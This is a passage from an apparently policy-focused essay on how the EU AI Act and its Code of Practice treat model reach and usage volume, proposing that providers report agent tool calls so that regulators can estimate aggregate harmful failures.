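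The EU's AI Act explicitly refers to scale. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model qualifies. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, quotes two criteria about reach. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The second is the number of registered end-users.

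These criteria help decide which models face stricter duties, but they don't limit how much a model is used. Once a model faces those duties, growth from 10,000 business users to 1 million doesn't by itself move it into a stricter category.

The duties themselves leave some room to consider how much a model is used. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show they comply with the Act. Signatories must define risk levels in terms of a model's capabilities, and may add other measures such as risk estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. The code also lists the number of users, the ease of running a model at scale and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk.

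Two other parts of the code could bring volume into a release decision. A provider has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and one of these could be exceeding a set number of actions per month. The code also gives staged access as an example of a safeguard, where the provider starts with vetted users and lets in more as monitoring results arrive. Staged access would work as a harm budget if the provider expanded it only while the expected total of harmful failures stayed below a fixed level, which the code permits but doesn't require.

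Regulators would also need better data on volume. Röttger and colleagues propose that large providers report each month how many people use each model. They prefer this to counting requests from customers' software, because one user may send a great many. Counting users suits their main concern, that a biased model could gradually influence the opinions of millions of people. But for agents, the number of requests is what matters, and a company whose agents take 1 million actions a day through a single account could count as one user.

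Their definition of reach also leaves out people who never use the model themselves, such as a stranger whose records an agent leaks. Counting everyone an agent might affect would be impractical, but a provider could count the agent's actions by adding the number of tool calls to the same monthly report, next to the number of users. If independent reviewers also checked a random sample of those calls for harmful failures, a regulator could estimate N × p for each model and see whether it was rising.
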